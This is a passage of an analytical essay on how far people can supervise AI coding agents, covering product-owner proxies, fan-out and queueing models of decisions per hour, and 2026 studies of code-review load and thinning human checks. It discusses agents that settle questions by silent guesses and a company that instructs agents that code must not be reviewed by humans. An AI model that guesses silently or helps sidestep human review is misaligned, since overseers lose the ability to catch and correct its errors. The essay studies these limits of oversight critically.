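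Both studies describe how large organisations arrange the work, but neither compares the results of projects with and without proxies. Bass cautions that his findings do not extend to small and medium-sized companies.

Dividing the role among several people can also leave part of it undone. At the New Zealand company, the developers expected both the product owner and the subject matter expert to be heavily involved in checking finished features. The product owner expected to do very little checking because he thought the expert was better suited to it. The expert was unsure what his own role was, so both could easily have left the checking undone.

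A product owner can also have authority over some decisions and be a proxy for others. Unger-Windeler and Klünder (2018), in *On the Tasks and Characteristics of Product Owners*, surveyed ten product owners at Baker Hughes, which makes equipment for drilling oil and gas wells. Nine described themselves as intermediaries. They commonly decided the order of the work but lacked the power to control releases, which depended on the plan for the wider system. They could tell a programmer which feature to build next, but might only be able to predict when someone else would decide to release it to the drilling site.

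### Should the product owner be the only channel?

Practitioners disagree about whether every question should go through the product owner. Verwijs and Overeem (2017) argue in *Myth 6* that it should not, and that the Scrum Guide never made the product owner the only person who may talk to stakeholders. They recall a team that spent an hour debating an unclear requirement when a one-minute phone call to a stakeholder would have settled it. They say that a product owner who is the only channel becomes a bottleneck, and that the developers never gain a deep understanding of what users need.

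A reader replied that without such a channel, stakeholders would constantly interrupt the developers and try to bypass the product owner to advance their own priorities. But the reader was content for developers to approach stakeholders, as long as they brought anything they learned back to the product owner to prioritize. Verwijs and Overeem also want the product owner to keep control of the list. Both sides would therefore let a programmer ask the shop's bookkeeper how refunds appear in the accounts, but wouldn't let the bookkeeper move her own requests to the top of the list.

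One of the teams in Lohan's study worked much like this. The proxy attended the monthly planning sessions, and between sessions the developers contacted individual customers for details. Major changes still required the proxy's approval. The developers said they got requirements in good time and could clear up ambiguous ones. Lohan recommended the arrangement to other teams, but these developers had worked with the same customer for four years and knew whom to call, so a new team might find it harder.

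Lohan also gives a reason to keep the proxy. The organisations used proxies partly to stop teams from pleasing individual customers at the expense of the organisation's goals. A proxy who turns down a request because it conflicts with those goals is therefore doing her job. Her filtering does harm when the developers don't know that she has left something out, or when she leaves it out because she misunderstood it.

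Kneafsey (2021), in *The 2 Best Product Owners I Ever Worked With*, gives the most favorable account of a proxy, despite having expected him to fail. Kneafsey writes that appointing a proxy typically leads to waste and frustration. At a global publisher, the natural product owner, Peter, was too busy for the role, so the company appointed Gerry, a business analyst with decades of experience but no power to decide. Gerry worked closely with Peter on the order of the work. Peter "rarely disagreed" with Gerry's day-to-day decisions, supported him when necessary and filled in when Gerry was away. The publisher later gave Gerry much greater authority, and the product went on to earn tens of millions a year.

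Kneafsey was writing about the best product owners he had known, so the story shows that a proxy can succeed but not how often one does. The fact that Peter rarely disagreed is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because he was too busy to do the job himself and could disagree only with decisions he knew about.

### Which answers to trust, and how often they are wrong

The proxies who did well in these accounts were in regular contact with the people they spoke for. Support staff talked to users every day, Gerry worked closely with Peter, and Don was a chemist who consulted other chemists. These proxies also had the authority to decide, as Don did, or could quickly get the backing of someone who had it. Judging by the success of the support staff, authority seems to matter less when the proxy is only reporting what users have experienced.

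A proxy with recent experience of a subject is therefore a reasonable source for questions about it that already have an answer. The shop assistant can say whether buyers usually keep their order numbers and which reasons they give for returning a mug. She can also make small choices that the owner has delegated and can easily undo, such as the wording of a button. The refund on the third mug is for the owner to decide, because it creates a policy, costs money, and the people who work in the shop disagree about it. Once the owner has decided that refunds on special offers are proportional to the price paid, the assistant can apply that rule to the next offer without asking.

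None of the studies measured how often customers would reverse their proxies' answers. Lohan's six out of ten is a share of people with concerns, and Keil and Carmel's 2.8 is an average of managers' opinions. Kneafsey's "rarely" is the closest to a reversal rate. If the shop assistant answers 20 questions a day and the owner would reverse 5% of her answers, the programmer builds one mistake into the form each day, or five if the owner would reverse 25%. These studies give no basis for choosing between the two percentages.

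Researchers could measure how often a proxy's answers differ from the customer's by asking the customer a sample of the questions the proxy had answered, without revealing the proxy's answers. An AI model that answered for the customer would need the same test. Some differences would arise because customers change their minds, so researchers would also have to ask the customer some questions twice, a few weeks apart, to see how often her own answers change. They would also need to record how serious each difference is, since a wrong refund matters more than a badly worded button. Counting the reversals already in a project's records would be easier, but it would miss every wrong answer that the customer never noticed.

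## How many agents can one person keep supplied with decisions?

Suppose the mug shop's programmers are now agents, and the owner answers all their questions herself instead of using proxies. She can still supervise only a limited number of them, and most of that limit follows from arithmetic.

If a considered decision takes her $s$ minutes, she can make at most $60/s$ of them an hour, or six if each takes ten minutes. This maximum rate for one person is the feedback ceiling. It does not depend on the agents' speed or number, so buying faster agents, or more of them, does not raise it. The ceiling also assumes that she does nothing else. If she gives the agents two hours a day and packs mugs for the rest, she can make at most 12 decisions a day.

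The ten minutes cover much more than typing a reply. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, studied people who each directed several simulated robots. They divided an interaction into four parts: checking on all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command took up a minor part of the time. The owner can type "$8" in two seconds, but only after she has read what the agent built and remembered how the offer works.

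Mistakes further reduce the number of decisions the owner can make in an hour. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models teams that check AI output, and it counts the later repair of an undetected error as part of the human time a task takes. If one in five of the owner's decisions comes back to her for correction and takes another 20 minutes, her average rises to 14 minutes per decision and she can make at most 4.3 an hour.

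### Fan-out

To turn decisions per hour into a number of agents, we need to know how long an agent can work between decisions. Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from the neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and the interaction effort, which is roughly the time a person spends on the robot at each intervention:

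$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

If an agent can build for 50 minutes before it needs a ten-minute decision, fan-out is 50/10 + 1 = 6, because five agents can work while the owner deals with the sixth. Olsen and Wood divide the time a robot is active by the interaction time, without adding one. This gives five in the example because it leaves out the agent that has stopped for a decision.

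Better robots raise fan-out substantially. Olsen and Wood ran competitions in which each person used 18 simulated robots to search a maze, with the same controls for every kind of robot. People kept an average of 1.46 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle. They kept 5.11 moving when the robots could plan a path around nearby obstacles, and 9.09 when the maze also had fewer obstacles. The calculated effort per interaction did not differ significantly between the kinds of robot, so the gain came from robots needing help less often.

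The formula can still mislead. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a longer neglect time may require more interaction. They give the example of a robot that can run alone for a long time on instructions in formal logic, but whose user spends so long writing them that nothing is gained. Similarly, the shop owner could let an agent run all day if she first wrote down her policy on every refund she could imagine, but then she would be back to writing a full specification. Olsen and Goodrich also expect interaction effort to grow with the number of robots, because the person has more to remember.

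Silent guesses can cause a different error, making neglect time look longer than it is. Neglect time ends when performance becomes unacceptable, even if the robot keeps working. An agent that settles on $8 without telling anyone may work for hours, and anyone who timed it would conclude that it needs little supervision. But if $8 is wrong, its neglect time ended at the third mug.

### When two agents need the same person

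Fan-out also assumes that agents take turns, with each one needing a decision just as the owner finishes with another. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested what happens without that assumption. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a military mission, in two half-hour sessions with seven or 13 unexpected events that required a change of plan. Cummings and Mitchell measured how long the drones waited and added that time to the formula:

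$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

In the busier session, the predicted number of drones one person could control fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the operator's planning software. It fell least with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Drones waited mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed anything. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was finishing with another drone, and they made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. One version of the software recommended ways to relieve busy periods in the schedule, and its users became so absorbed in following the recommendations that they lost track of the drones.

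Only three people used each version, and everyone supervised exactly four drones, so the lower capacities were calculated with the formula rather than observed. The formula also counts an agent's waiting time as time used by the operator. That may suit a drone that flies into danger while it waits, but a coding agent that has stopped is only idle. The finding about unnoticed problems probably applies more widely, because an agent's message to the owner joins a queue she can see, but if the agent guesses without telling her, the guess goes unnoticed until she happens to find it.

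### A queue with one person

A standard model shows how much agents wait when they do stop and ask. Operations researchers call it a finite-source queue because the requests come from a fixed group whose members go back to work once served. Jaiswal (1966) reviewed its simplest use, in which factory machines break down and wait for a repairer. Here the agents correspond to the machines and the owner to the repairer.

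Let $N$ be the number of agents, $Z$ the average minutes an agent works between decisions, and $s$ the average minutes per decision. Both times vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Let $p_k$ be the share of the time during which exactly $k$ agents are working. Over a long period, the number of working agents rises from $k-1$ to $k$ as often as it falls back. It rises when the owner finishes a decision, at a rate of $1/s$ per minute, and falls when any of the $k$ working agents reaches a question, at a rate of $k/Z$. Therefore

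$$\frac{p_{k-1}}{s} = \frac{k\,p_k}{Z}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p_k = \frac{a^k}{k!}\,p_0 \quad\text{with } a = \frac{Z}{s}$$

The owner has nothing to decide only when all $N$ agents are working. The shares must add up to 1, so

$$p_N = \frac{a^N/N!}{1 + a + a^2/2! + \dots + a^N/N!}, \qquad \text{decisions per hour} = \frac{60}{s}\,(1 - p_N)$$

If three agents each work for 50 minutes between ten-minute decisions, $a = 5$. The terms in the denominator are 1, 5, 12.5 and 20.83, and their sum is 39.33. All three agents are working at the same time for 20.83/39.33, or 53%, of the time. The owner is busy for the other 47% and makes 0.47 × 6 = 2.8 decisions an hour, so each agent gets a decision about every 64 minutes. The agent's work and the decision take 60 of those minutes, and the agent waits for the other four or so.

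| Agents | Work between decisions | Decisions per hour | Average wait | Owner's time in use | Agent's time spent working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 min | 2.8 | 4 min | 47% | 78% |
| 6 | 50 min | 4.8 | 14 min | 81% | 67% |
| 12 | 50 min | 6.0 | 60 min | over 99% | 42% |
| 6, five times faster | 10 min | 6.0 | 40 min | over 99% | 17% |

The fan-out calculation gave six agents. If every stretch of work lasted exactly 50 minutes and every decision exactly ten, six agents could take turns without waiting and together get six decisions an hour. Random times reduce that to 4.8, because the owner is sometimes idle and at other times has three agents waiting. Doubling the number of agents to 12 yields only 23% more decisions, and each agent then spends more time waiting for the owner than working.

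She may not want to be busy even 81% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, four agents keep the owner busy 60% of the time and five keep her busy 72%, so a 70% limit would restrict her to four. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggests that operators may be more effective when they work below maximum capacity.

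### Five times the pace

In the last row of the table, there are still six agents, but each works five times faster. They need the same number of decisions per unit of work, so each now stops for a decision after ten minutes of work instead of 50. The group gets 6.0 decisions an hour instead of 4.8 and finishes only 24% more work, and fan-out falls from six to two.

Olsen and Wood tested something close to this when they varied the speed of their simulated robots. When robots that could bounce off obstacles moved five times faster, the average number in motion fell from 4.44 to 1.62. Multiplying the number in motion by their speed gives about 1.8 times the total distance, which is more than the queue model predicts. Each command moved a fast robot about 1.5 times as far as a slow one, and people spent somewhat less effort on each interaction. Olsen and Wood suggest this was partly because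 people had fewer active robots to track. But distance is only a rough measure of work, since a robot can travel a long way without finding anything.

The same arithmetic applies to the customer in Koskela and Abrahamsson's case study, who spent 21% of his effort helping one team. If agents did that team's work at five times the pace, with the same number of questions per unit of work and the same time per question, he would need 5 × 21% = 105% of his effort, or 42 hours in a 40-hour week. He would reach the 70% threshold at only 3.3 times the original pace. To keep him to 70% at five times the pace, the agents would have to ask a third fewer questions per unit of work, or he would have to answer each one in two-thirds of the time.

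A customer who must get several departments to agree before she can answer has a much larger $s$ than he does, and faster agents don't shorten those meetings.

### Agents that keep working

In the queue model, agents stop until they get an answer. In practice, an agent may be able to leave the refund rule aside and build the page that shows past orders.

Giving agents other work while they wait makes better use of them but cannot raise the maximum number of decisions the owner can make in an hour. In the example, four agents that stop for each answer get 3.6 decisions an hour. If they always have other work to do, they raise 4.8 questions an hour, and the owner can answer them all. But a question then waits 40 minutes on average instead of six or seven, because the agents keep raising new questions while earlier ones are waiting.

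With six agents, the owner can't keep up. They raise 7.2 questions an hour and she answers six, so she ends an eight-hour day with about ten unanswered. If the six agents are also five times faster, they raise 36 an hour and leave about 240 unanswered. If agents instead stop and wait for each answer, the queue can never be longer than the number of agents.

Work that depends on the missing answer may also have to be redone if the agent guesses wrong. Suppose a fast agent guesses $8, asks for confirmation and keeps working. During a 40-minute wait, it builds as much on that guess as a slower agent would in more than three hours.

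How much the length of decisions varies also matters. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result for queues in which requests arrive at random and do not stop coming when the person is busy:

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{1+c^2}{2} \cdot s$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of time the owner is busy, and $c^2$ is the variance of decision times divided by the square of their mean. The four agents that never stop keep the owner busy 80% of the time, so the first term is 4. If every decision takes exactly ten minutes, $c^2$ is 0 and questions wait 20 minutes. If nine decisions in ten take five minutes and the tenth takes 55, the mean is still ten minutes, but $c^2$ is 2.25 and the wait is 65 minutes.

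A tool can therefore shorten the average decision and still lengthen the queue, if it makes most decisions quick and a few very slow. For example, a summary may have this effect if it helps the owner approve nine changes at a glance but the tenth contains an error that takes her an hour to sort out. Bartolucci and Vivo derive these effects mathematically and do not measure them in a workplace, but the formula requires few assumptions, and such long decisions are easy to imagine.

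### Batches and extra people

Answering several questions together can raise the ceiling. Suppose the owner spends six of her ten minutes reading the agent's work and recalling the background, and four deciding. Three questions from the same agent take 30 minutes if asked separately, but 6 + 3 × 4 = 18 minutes if asked together, which raises her ceiling from six decisions an hour to ten.

How much time batching saves depends on how long the person spends getting reacquainted with the work. Cummings and Mitchell tried to measure that time separately but could not, because mouse clicks show when an operator selects a drone but not when she has understood its situation. Batching also suits only questions that don't depend on each other, so the questions about broken mugs and their postage would still have to come one at a time. And the first question in a batch has to wait for the last, so the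 agent must set that part of the work aside or guess.

Adding a second person raises the limit more reliably. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a chapter of lecture notes on the factory version of the model, compares ways to assign ten repairers to 60 machines. When each repairer looks after six machines, the factory makes 35.3 parts a day. When all ten share the 60 machines, it makes 39.7, because no repairer is idle while a machine waits for repair.

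Suppose the shop owner takes on a business partner, and the shop runs 12 agents. If each partner supervises six, the agents get a total of 9.7 decisions an hour and wait an average of 14 minutes for each one. If either partner can answer any agent, they get 10.3 decisions an hour and wait ten minutes. Sharing the agents this way only works if both partners have the knowledge and authority to answer any question, and would give the same answer.

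### How often do long tasks need a person?

The remaining assumption is that agents need a decision after every 50 minutes of work. The result would change most if they needed fewer decisions, as with the maze robots. There is little recent evidence on how often agents need decisions, and much of it does not measure decisions per hour.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields. Of these, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Ten steps suggests a short neglect time, but a step can be a one-second file search or an hour-long test, so the figure does not convert into minutes. Developers may also have set some of those limits out of caution.

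More accurate agents do not always need less supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If each review took ten minutes, one person could keep up with about 15 tasks an hour from the first system or 20 from the second.

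OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the company's researchers' successful 4-to-8-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would take, so the agent may have finished much sooner. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the tasks and excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

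Long tasks therefore still needed people often, even at a company that builds the agents and whose staff know them well. But the figure doesn't distinguish tasks with one intervention from tasks with ten, and that difference greatly affects how many tasks one person can serve. Suppose half the tasks need help and each intervention takes ten minutes. If each of those tasks needs one intervention, the average across all tasks is five minutes of a person's time, and one person can serve 12 tasks an hour. If each needs ten, the average is 50 minutes, and one person can serve just over one task an hour.

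Some of the interventions may have been unnecessary. Olsen and Wood found their users often redirected a robot before it got stuck, because they saw trouble ahead or did not trust it, and OpenAI's researchers may do the same. But the figure leaves out any time people spent on tasks that failed.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas before June the agents' total had been below the humans'. This ratio is close to the three agents in the first row of the table, but it is weak evidence of how many agents one person could supervise well. It is an average over very uneven use. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents can also run overnight, when nobody is there to answer them.

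Even if agents no longer needed decisions while they worked, the product owner would still have to accept the finished work. Suppose she needs 20 minutes to test a refund form properly, trying refunds for whole orders, single mugs and broken mugs. She can accept at most three forms an hour, however quickly agents build them.

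## Has human review become the limit in AI-assisted software work?

If a person can make only so many decisions an hour, companies that write more code with AI should see a growing backlog of work to check. Several studies from 2026 show how far this has happened. They mostly cover code review and count or time pull requests (code changes that developers submit for review and merging) on platforms such as GitHub.

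### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. Because the company did not limit spending on AI tools, the paper treats its results as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

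The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably does not account for all of this increase. He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI tools with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains since adoption of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

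The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Review slowed down at first. In early 2025, 90% of the merged pull requests that drew a written comment from a human reviewer were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. This figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The same measure for all merged pull requests peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed human review. The company kept up this way rather than through faster reviews.

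He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that were merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Pull request authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are reasons to doubt that quality suddenly dropped. But the researchers had no records of releases or of the company's planned tasks, so they can't say whether its customers got twice as much useful software.

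### More code, but no clear rise in finished features

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University had records of planned tasks from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams. The data covered 300 million work events and more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they worked out when each company started using AI tools and compared changes across companies that started at different times.

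After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits (saved bundles of changes) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports no statistically significant change in the rate at which companies closed Issues and Epics, the entries that track tasks and major features in tools such as Jira. The size and complexity of those tasks did not change either.

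The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers' comments per pull request almost certainly rose by 35%, the figure given in the article's text and by UA.News. The article's summary gives 49%, but that is the rise in time. Reviewers also asked for changes on nearly twice the share of pull requests as before, and the share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%.

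If the number of employees stayed the same, each reviewer had only about 8% more to review, because pull requests rose by 23% and the number of reviewers by 14%. This is far less than the doubling at the company He and colleagues studied, but it could still cause long delays. By the queue formula given earlier, if a reviewer is already busy 78% of the time, 8% more work lengthens the average wait by about half. The extra corrections would add more time, including time developers spent fixing their code.

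TechRadar quotes the paper's conclusion that "code review becomes the bottleneck". The figures are better evidence that review slows work down than that it limits how much gets finished. Suppose a team used to open 100 pull requests a month and now opens 123, each of which takes 3.45 days longer to merge. If the same share get merged, the team will soon be merging 23% more each month, because a constant delay postpones merges without reducing their number.

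Review would limit the amount of finished work if reviewers could not keep up and open pull requests kept accumulating. The average delay doesn't show whether this happened. Finished work may instead have shown no significant change because more pull requests went unmerged, because each feature took more of them, or because developers used the extra capacity for small improvements that nobody had listed as tasks. Output may also have risen modestly without the study detecting it.

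When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of the study, based on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it wrote that pull requests in its own data were moving through faster. Like the later version, the preliminary one found no significant increase in features shipped. The later slowdown might reflect the spread of agents, which write whole changes, whereas earlier assistants mostly completed code that people were typing.

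### From commits to releases

A third study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), looked at individual developers and followed their work further towards the user. It combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of when they started using AI tools. It compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately.

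The effects shrink at each step from lines of code to releases. These figures are for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

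Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much extra code helps depends on how well it can substitute for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that it substitutes poorly. If $X$ is the work arriving from the earlier stage, $H$ is human effort, and both start at 1, this elasticity gives an output of

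$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

With equal weights, chosen only for illustration, doubling the incoming work while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even unlimited incoming work would raise output by only 26%, because the work still requires human effort.

This is a plausible explanation of the figures, but the researchers did not observe anyone holding up a release. They chose the elasticity that best fits the decline in the table, so the decline is not independent evidence for the model. Developers might also be putting more into each release. If pull requests rise to 2.5 times their earlier level and releases to 1.3 times, the average release could contain nearly twice as many pull requests. The number of releases would then understate how much new software reached users. The data also leave out most software that companies build for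 their own use.

### How long do agents' changes wait?

LinearB, which sells tools for managing software teams, reports a much larger delay for agents' work. Its figures, published in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN, cover 2.7 million pull requests by 83,000 developers at 253 organisations. Agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as others. Within 30 days, the best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' pull requests and 92% of those written by people, while weaker organisations merged only 37% of agents' pull requests. LinearB was promoting a product meant to solve this problem, so these figures need further support.

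He and colleagues found a far smaller difference than LinearB did. At their company, AI-written pull requests waited about 15% longer for a first human review than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The findings may differ partly because those changes had a developer's name on them, and that developer could ask a colleague for a review. LinearB notes that a change an agent produced on its own may have no clear owner. If so, some of the fivefold wait LinearB found comes from nobody pursuing the review, and hiring more reviewers would do little to shorten that part of the wait.

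Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects were merged several times faster than people's. They warn that some trends in their data reverse under equally reasonable choices of analysis, such as whether to count a developer who starts an agent as an independent reviewer of its work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a median wait for a first human review of 12.6 hours for Claude Code and between one and four hours for four other agents. Claude Code's pull requests were also several times larger, so reviewers may have put off the longest ones.

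### When approved changes wait for release

Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing programs, argues that code review is not the real constraint for most teams. It asks developers how many changes have passed review but not yet reached users. If the number is well above zero, it says, the delay comes after review, in manual checks, approval meetings or a release process that makes frequent releases difficult. By its figures, 92% of teams release changes in batches and 8% release each change independently.

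The objection is right about delay in some teams. Suppose the mug shop updates its website on the first of each month. A change that a reviewer approves at a random time waits another 15 days on average, so cutting a day from review would barely shorten the total time.

But review may still affect how much gets released when changes go out in batches. If the shop's reviewers approve 30 changes in a month instead of 20, the next update contains 30. The release process limits the number only if it can't take every change that is ready, and then the backlog grows from one update to the next. Counting the waiting changes once, as Octopus Deploy suggests, can't distinguish a growing backlog from one that empties every month.

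Monthly releases do not reduce the average delay from slower review either. Chen and Stratton found a rise of 3.45 days in review time. A change held up that long has about an 11.5% chance (3.45/30) of missing the release it would have made, in which case it waits another 30 days. Across many changes, the average delay is still 3.45 days.

Figures from CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests, provide a rough test of where work stops. If release were the only obstacle, more changes would pass review, enter the main branch (the shared version of the program) and wait there. According to Larridin, which also sells tools for measuring AI use, CircleCI found that the median team's activity rose 15% on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, but fell 7% on the main branch. The extra work on these teams therefore seems to have stopped before reaching release, the stage Octopus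 Deploy blames. It may have stopped for review, but failed tests or abandoned experiments would produce the same figures.

The objection is harder to dismiss for the other studies. He and colleagues had no release data, so the additional merged changes at their company may have waited weeks for release. The figures from Demirer and colleagues imply that pull requests per release nearly doubled, which larger batches would also produce.

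### Fast delivery is not the same as adequate supervision

Whether review slows delivery is a separate question from whether people supervise the work adequately, as the company with the doubling target shows. By 2026, review was no longer preventing it from merging twice as many pull requests per developer. But the share of pull requests that no person reviewed had risen from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so roughly nine times as many went without human review. Someone measuring only delivery would conclude that the bottleneck had eased, even though people were reviewing a smaller share of the work.

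A company can eliminate the wait for human reviewers by abolishing human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The paper contrasts this with the guidelines of Debian, an open-source operating system, which require a person to review every pull request. Debian's rule may well cause longer waits, but we can't judge whether either policy is safe from the length of the wait.

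To judge that, we would need to know what went wrong in the changes that nobody reviewed. The flat rate of reversals found by He and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, and many of the unreviewed changes may have been trivial. However, a team reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, so a refund form that wrongly pays $8 would count as a success in these statistics until the owner checks her accounts.

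Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of those asked, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the volume of reviews since colleagues began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. Sixty per cent said they saw overly large pull requests more often than before, and 13% said less often. Having an AI tool help with reviews was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. About 9% of those invited took part, and developers who were struggling may have been more likely to reply.

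### Reviewers who have to ask what the change is for

The same survey suggests that part of the extra work in code review concerns the purpose of a change rather than its code. Of the 322 developers who answered these questions, 56% said they now spent more effort checking that a pull request addressed the right problem, and 15% disagreed. In addition, 44% said that pull request authors discussed the design with them in advance less than they used to, and 20% disagreed.

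Interviews by Newman and colleagues help explain this. Developers can now try out a design by having AI build it, so some teams review the design and the finished code together in a single pull request. One reviewer often found additions that might not have been intentional. The reviewer would ask whether the author had meant to include them, and said that "often the answer is no".

This matters for acceptance as well as for code review. A programmer at the mug shop who once would have asked about refunds before writing the form may now send a colleague a complete form that pays $8. The colleague has to work out whether $8 is right. If she decides without asking the owner, she becomes a proxy whom nobody chose, like the tester at one of Martin's companies, and she may know less about refunds than the shop assistant does. If she spends time finding out, the platform will record it as code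 review.

### Is product management the new bottleneck?

Computer scientist and Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng is among those who claim that product management, the work of deciding what to build, has become the new bottleneck. If he is right, the mug shop will gain little from faster programming or code review, because the forms can't be finished until the owner settles her refund policy.

Others in the industry partly agree. An article from the publisher O'Reilly says that writing code never held up shipping. Its list of what did starts with product decisions, followed by design reviews, quality checks, compliance, infrastructure and release processes. Jellyfish names requirements gathering and design decisions among several possible reasons why faster coding has not produced more features. But O'Reilly also describes a June 2026 talk in which Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude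 Code at Anthropic, said that verification, code review and security had become her team's bottlenecks. Her team builds a tool for programmers, so its members may be able to answer many product questions themselves, as the developers could at the small toolmaker that Keil and Carmel describe.

These are opinions, some based on experience, and the measurements do not show whether they are right. We would expect Chen and Stratton's result if companies could write code faster but could not decide any faster which features to build, and equally if each feature now required more changes and corrections.

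Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the new software. In four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, they found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in the total use of apps in their first three months. The share of new apps that failed to reach even a modest audience rose. Developers might be building things nobody needs, which better product decisions could prevent, or users might be slow to discover new apps. The researchers say they cannot tell from their data whether the cause is poor quality or slow discovery.

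A calculation shows why the claim is plausible. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI use was associated with 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features per developer. If each pull request still took the same share of a product owner's time, a product owner who had spent 40% of her week on them would now need 84%. The study does not report how many product owners the company had or whether work was waiting for them.

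Neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues measured how long work waited for a product decision, and the reported results of Chen and Stratton's study do not include it. Most of their measures would miss such a wait, because a pull request is timed only from when a developer or agent submits it. If an agent asks the owner about the third mug and waits three days before building the form, those three days do not count towards review time. If the agent guesses instead, there is no wait, and a correction a month later appears as a new bug fix. He and colleagues found that bug fixes per developer had grown faster than features, to 2.6 times their earlier level. They could not tell whether those fixes dealt with old defects or new ones, let alone whether any corrected a wrong guess about what a customer wanted.

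Companies could measure the wait for product decisions directly by recording when someone raises a question, when a person with authority starts on it, and when the answer arrives. They would also have to record the questions that agents settled by guessing, since a team whose agents never ask would otherwise appear to have no bottleneck. Task records like those in Jellyfish's data could supply part of this information if teams marked each task waiting for a decision. Researchers could then compare the wait with the 10.48 days the average pull request now takes to merge.

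## Does the human check weaken as the volume grows?

A team that measures how long its reviews take can miss a shortage of human attention, because reviewers may keep up by looking less closely. No backlog forms, since they still approve work promptly.

Suppose the owner of the mug shop spends an hour a day testing new versions of the refund form, and a proper test takes 20 minutes. As agents deliver more versions, she divides the same hour among them:

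| Versions a day | Time for each | What she has time to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 min | Try refunds for whole orders, single mugs and broken mugs |
| 6 | 10 min | Try a whole order and a single mug |
| 12 | 5 min | Read the agent's summary and try a whole order |
| 60 | 1 min | See that the tests pass, and approve |

At 12 versions a day, she no longer tests returning a single mug, so she misses the $8 refund. She relies instead on the agent's summary and tests, but the agent based both on the same guess as the code. At 60 a day, she approves everything that doesn't look wrong at a glance.

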